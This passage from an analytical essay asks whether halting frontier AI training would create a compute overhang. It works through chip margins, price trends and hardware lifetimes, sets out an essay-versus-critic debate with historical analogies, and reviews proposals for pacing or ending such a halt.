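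Converting these gains into years requires the growth rate for whole data centres, which could differ from the rate for chips. Epoch's estimated yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million with H100 servers to $8.5 million with GB200 racks. Adjusting for each chip's speed and power use, a dollar bought about twice as much computing in the newer data centre. The two chips reached the market about two years apart, so computing per dollar grew a little over 40% a year. Part of the change comes from a larger site and updated prices in the model, but the rate is close enough to 49% to use the same conversion.

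Halving GPU prices would then give someone building a data centre the equivalent of about nine months of progress, instead of 1.7 years. Even cutting them to a quarter would give only about 15 months.

A company that already has an empty building with power would do better, because it pays only for the computing hardware, and GPUs are 68% of that cost. It would get 1.5 times as much hardware for its money if GPU prices halved, and twice as much if they fell to a quarter. A halt that left sites half filled would create more buyers of this kind.

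Longer hardware lifetimes would add to the gain. If equipment lasted seven years and GPUs cost half as much, the yearly cost of a gigawatt in Epoch's model would fall from $8.5 billion to about $5.4 billion, so a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much computing as before. Owners could count on this gain only if they expected no better chips to come out for most of those seven years.

### What remains when demand returns

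Nvidia's margin recovered within two quarters of its low in 2022, and it could do so again after a halt. Suppose a halt lowers prices enough to double FLOP per dollar at the start, and FLOP per dollar then grows 15% a year. After three years it would be 3.0 times its original level, compared with 3.3 times on the old trend of 49% a year. If vendors then reversed the price cut, it would drop to 1.5 times the original level, leaving buyers of new chips about two years behind where they would have been without the halt.

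Prices could even rise above their old level for a time if every developer tried to resume frontier training at once, because they would be bidding against each other for limited supply. Suppliers would probably stop expanding during a long halt, and they couldn't catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale data centre.

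Two things could make the lower price last. Suppliers might keep idle factories ready to restart, so there would be spare capacity when demand returned. Rivals might also have won customers from Nvidia during the slump, and those customers would have software that runs on other chips. Margins would recover once buyers were queuing again if the loss of that queue was the only reason they fell, but they might not if competition had lowered them.

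A company keeps the chips it bought at a low price even if the price later rises. For example, a company might start with no chips, spend the same amount on them every year, and lose 9% of its working chips annually, the failure rate McNulty gives. If the price were halved for the first three years, the company would end that period with twice as many working chips as it would have had at the old price. If the old price then returned, the company would have 1.5 times as many two years later and 1.3 times as many five years later, because the cheap chips would fail and make up less of its stock. New designs would shrink the advantage further, because each old chip would provide a smaller share of the company's computing power.

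How fast that happens depends on how much design work the halt stopped. Cottier and colleagues write down a chip's value by about 28% in its first year to account for hardware progress. They ignore failures because the effect seemed small compared with that progress. If hardware improved by only 15% a year, a chip would lose about 13% by the same reasoning, and failures would matter nearly as much as obsolescence. Cheap chips would then remain useful well into the period after the halt.

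Only companies with money to spend during the slump get this gain. A developer that saved its cash until the halt ended could find that prices had already recovered.

### Cheaper computing and more computing

A price cut lets a given budget buy more chips, but it adds none to the installed base by itself, and the budget may shrink too. If the price halves and spending falls 60%, buyers get 20% fewer chips. In the pricing example, buyers bought more chips than before only under full competition with enough factory capacity, and even then only 25% more.

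Recent growth in computing power has also depended heavily on rising spending. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If FLOP per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending must have grown by a factor of about 1.7. If a halt doubled FLOP per dollar but stopped the growth in spending, the computing power sold each quarter would fall below its previous trend within a year and a half.

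The amount of computing that developers could use after a halt would depend mainly on how inference and other uses changed during the halt. In a hypothetical case, frontier R&D uses 20 of 100 installed units of computing. During a three-year halt, owners move those 20 units to other uses, replace chips that fail and otherwise buy only what they need. When the halt ends, frontier R&D again takes a fifth of the total.

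| Case | Installed computing after three years | Computing for frontier R&D, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, and all uses double every year | 800 | 8 times |
| Halt, and other uses double every year | 640 | 6.4 times |
| Halt, and other uses grow 50% a year | 270 | 2.7 times |
| Halt, and other uses grow 20% a year | 138 | 1.4 times |

This calculation doesn't include chip prices, although cheaper chips could be one reason for other uses to grow. In the second row, developers could return to training with 6.4 times as much computing even if Nvidia had never cut its prices, though they would still have less than without the halt. The chips would already be in use, so a developer would have to take them from paying customers or wait for new ones.

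### The debate over a compute overhang

People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether progress would jump suddenly after a halt in AI development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a developer that stops for a year catches up with where it would have been, while in the other it resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind. The actual result would presumably fall somewhere between the two.

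AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt that developers would fully catch up after a halt. Developers learn from each training run, so a run ten times as large goes better if they have already done the smaller one. Revenue and investment also depend on recent progress. AI Impacts notes that cheaper computing could let developers scale up quickly, but sets that possibility aside. A collapse in chip margins during a halt would make computing cheaper without any new hardware.

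#### Would a halt slow every input?

An essay written in 2023 and published later argues that a pause would reduce investment in every input to AI progress. Chip companies would spend less on better designs and new factories, investors would fund less research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Each of these can become a bottleneck, and some must happen in sequence. The essay concludes that developers would need a long time to use up an overhang, and that an overhang would do harm mainly if they could use it up within months, because researchers would then have less time to study increasingly powerful systems than without a pause.

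In a reply, a critic assumes that Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as good at inference as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing. The critic multiplies that by 64 for better software and by 8 for budgets that double every year, which would make a training run effectively about 32,000 times larger.

The hardware factor is far too high. At a growth rate of 49% a year, computing per dollar increases 3.3-fold in three years and takes more than ten years to increase 64-fold. One reason for the difference is that Nvidia has released new generations of gaming cards about two years apart, so three generations take about six years.

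Adding a price cut brings the total only slightly closer to the critic's number. The next table leaves out software and uses the assumption that spending doubles each year, which is generous for a period when frontier training is banned.

| Growth after three years | Critic's projection | Measured trend | Measured trend, with chip prices halved | Growth slowed to 15%, with chip prices halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
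| Computing per dollar | 64 times | 3.3 times | 6.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Spending on a training run | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| Computing for a training run | 512 times | 26 times | 53 times | 24 times |

The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 125. In the critic's projection, developers that stopped for three years would come back with four times as much computing as if they had never stopped. If hardware instead improved at the measured rate, they would come back with less than half of what the trend implies, even at half the old chip price. Training computing has doubled every 5.2 months, so halving chip prices would have about the same effect as five months of growth.

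These figures support the essay's view of the size of the hardware overhang, but they don't show how much software would improve. The critic expects hobbyists and ordinary companies to keep making models more efficient, because a pause would probably cap only the largest training runs. Another participant in the discussion thinks such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem unsolved.

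*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs that developers can use up at different speeds. A cut in margins fits best under hardware, but unlike a better chip design, it can disappear when demand returns.

#### Would Nvidia's plans change?

The two sides also disagree about how closely hardware progress follows demand from AI developers. The essay's author points out that GPUs were scarce even during the 2023 boom, which suggests that manufacturers were cautious about expanding, and they would surely be more cautious after losing some of their largest customers. The critic answers that factories take time to build and that Nvidia has other customers, including people who run existing models.

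Frontier R&D uses about a fifth of AI computing, which supports the critic on this point, because Nvidia would still have a large market to design chips for if inference kept growing. Nvidia also raised its research spending during the 2022 slump. But a long halt that damaged investors' hopes for AI would reduce demand for every use and leave less money for chip design.

The critic also argues that Nvidia caused part of the shortage by choosing to make fewer chips and keep the price high. It could do this because it had almost no competition in AI chips that customers could buy. The critic expects the monopoly to end, and uses the term "underhang" to mean that the world has less hardware now than it will have once competition arrives.

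The restriction of output that the critic has in mind fits a slump better than the present shortage. In the pricing example, factory capacity limited supply during the shortage, and the seller chose to make fewer chips than it could only after half the buyers had left. A halt would therefore lead Nvidia to hold back production, and chips it never made could not add to an overhang.

Competition could still release the hidden supply, with or without a halt. If rivals with idle factories forced Nvidia to cut prices, buyers would get more chips at lower prices. Margins add most to the worry about overhang in this case. But rivals would have to keep investing while demand was weak, when, according to the essay, they would probably invest less.

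#### What other technologies suggest

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a pause followed by rapid catch-up. Its closest match is the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress on the record resumed in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. The record then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach its old trend.

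The same analysis suggests that such cases are rare partly because a ban reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs. Record-breaking cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers carried on without them. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so a ban on AI would probably slow progress on both.

A halt to frontier training alone would fall between these cases. Demand for inference would keep funding better chips, as the aircraft industry kept funding better engines, but the chip makers would lose a much larger customer than the engine makers did. A reader commented on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the historical record is a poor guide to AI.

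#### How the halt ends

A developer can make up almost all of a short delay to one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining while its other research continues. In the model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The result doesn't depend on cheaper chips. The developer catches up easily because it keeps its researchers, experiments and hardware throughout.

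Stopping the research as well would leave less to catch up with afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Even then, engineers could find cheaper ways to run models, and companies might generate training data before the pause to use after it. The rule would also move the freed chips straight into the inference market and push down chip rents.

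An overhang causes a jump only if the limit disappears suddenly. AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling on training gradually instead of letting it expire. AI Futures Project proposes a later stage in which frontier companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, whereas about half went to R&D in 2025. Their total computing would have to grow roughly tenfold before that 5% matched what they previously used for R&D, however cheaply they had bought the chips.
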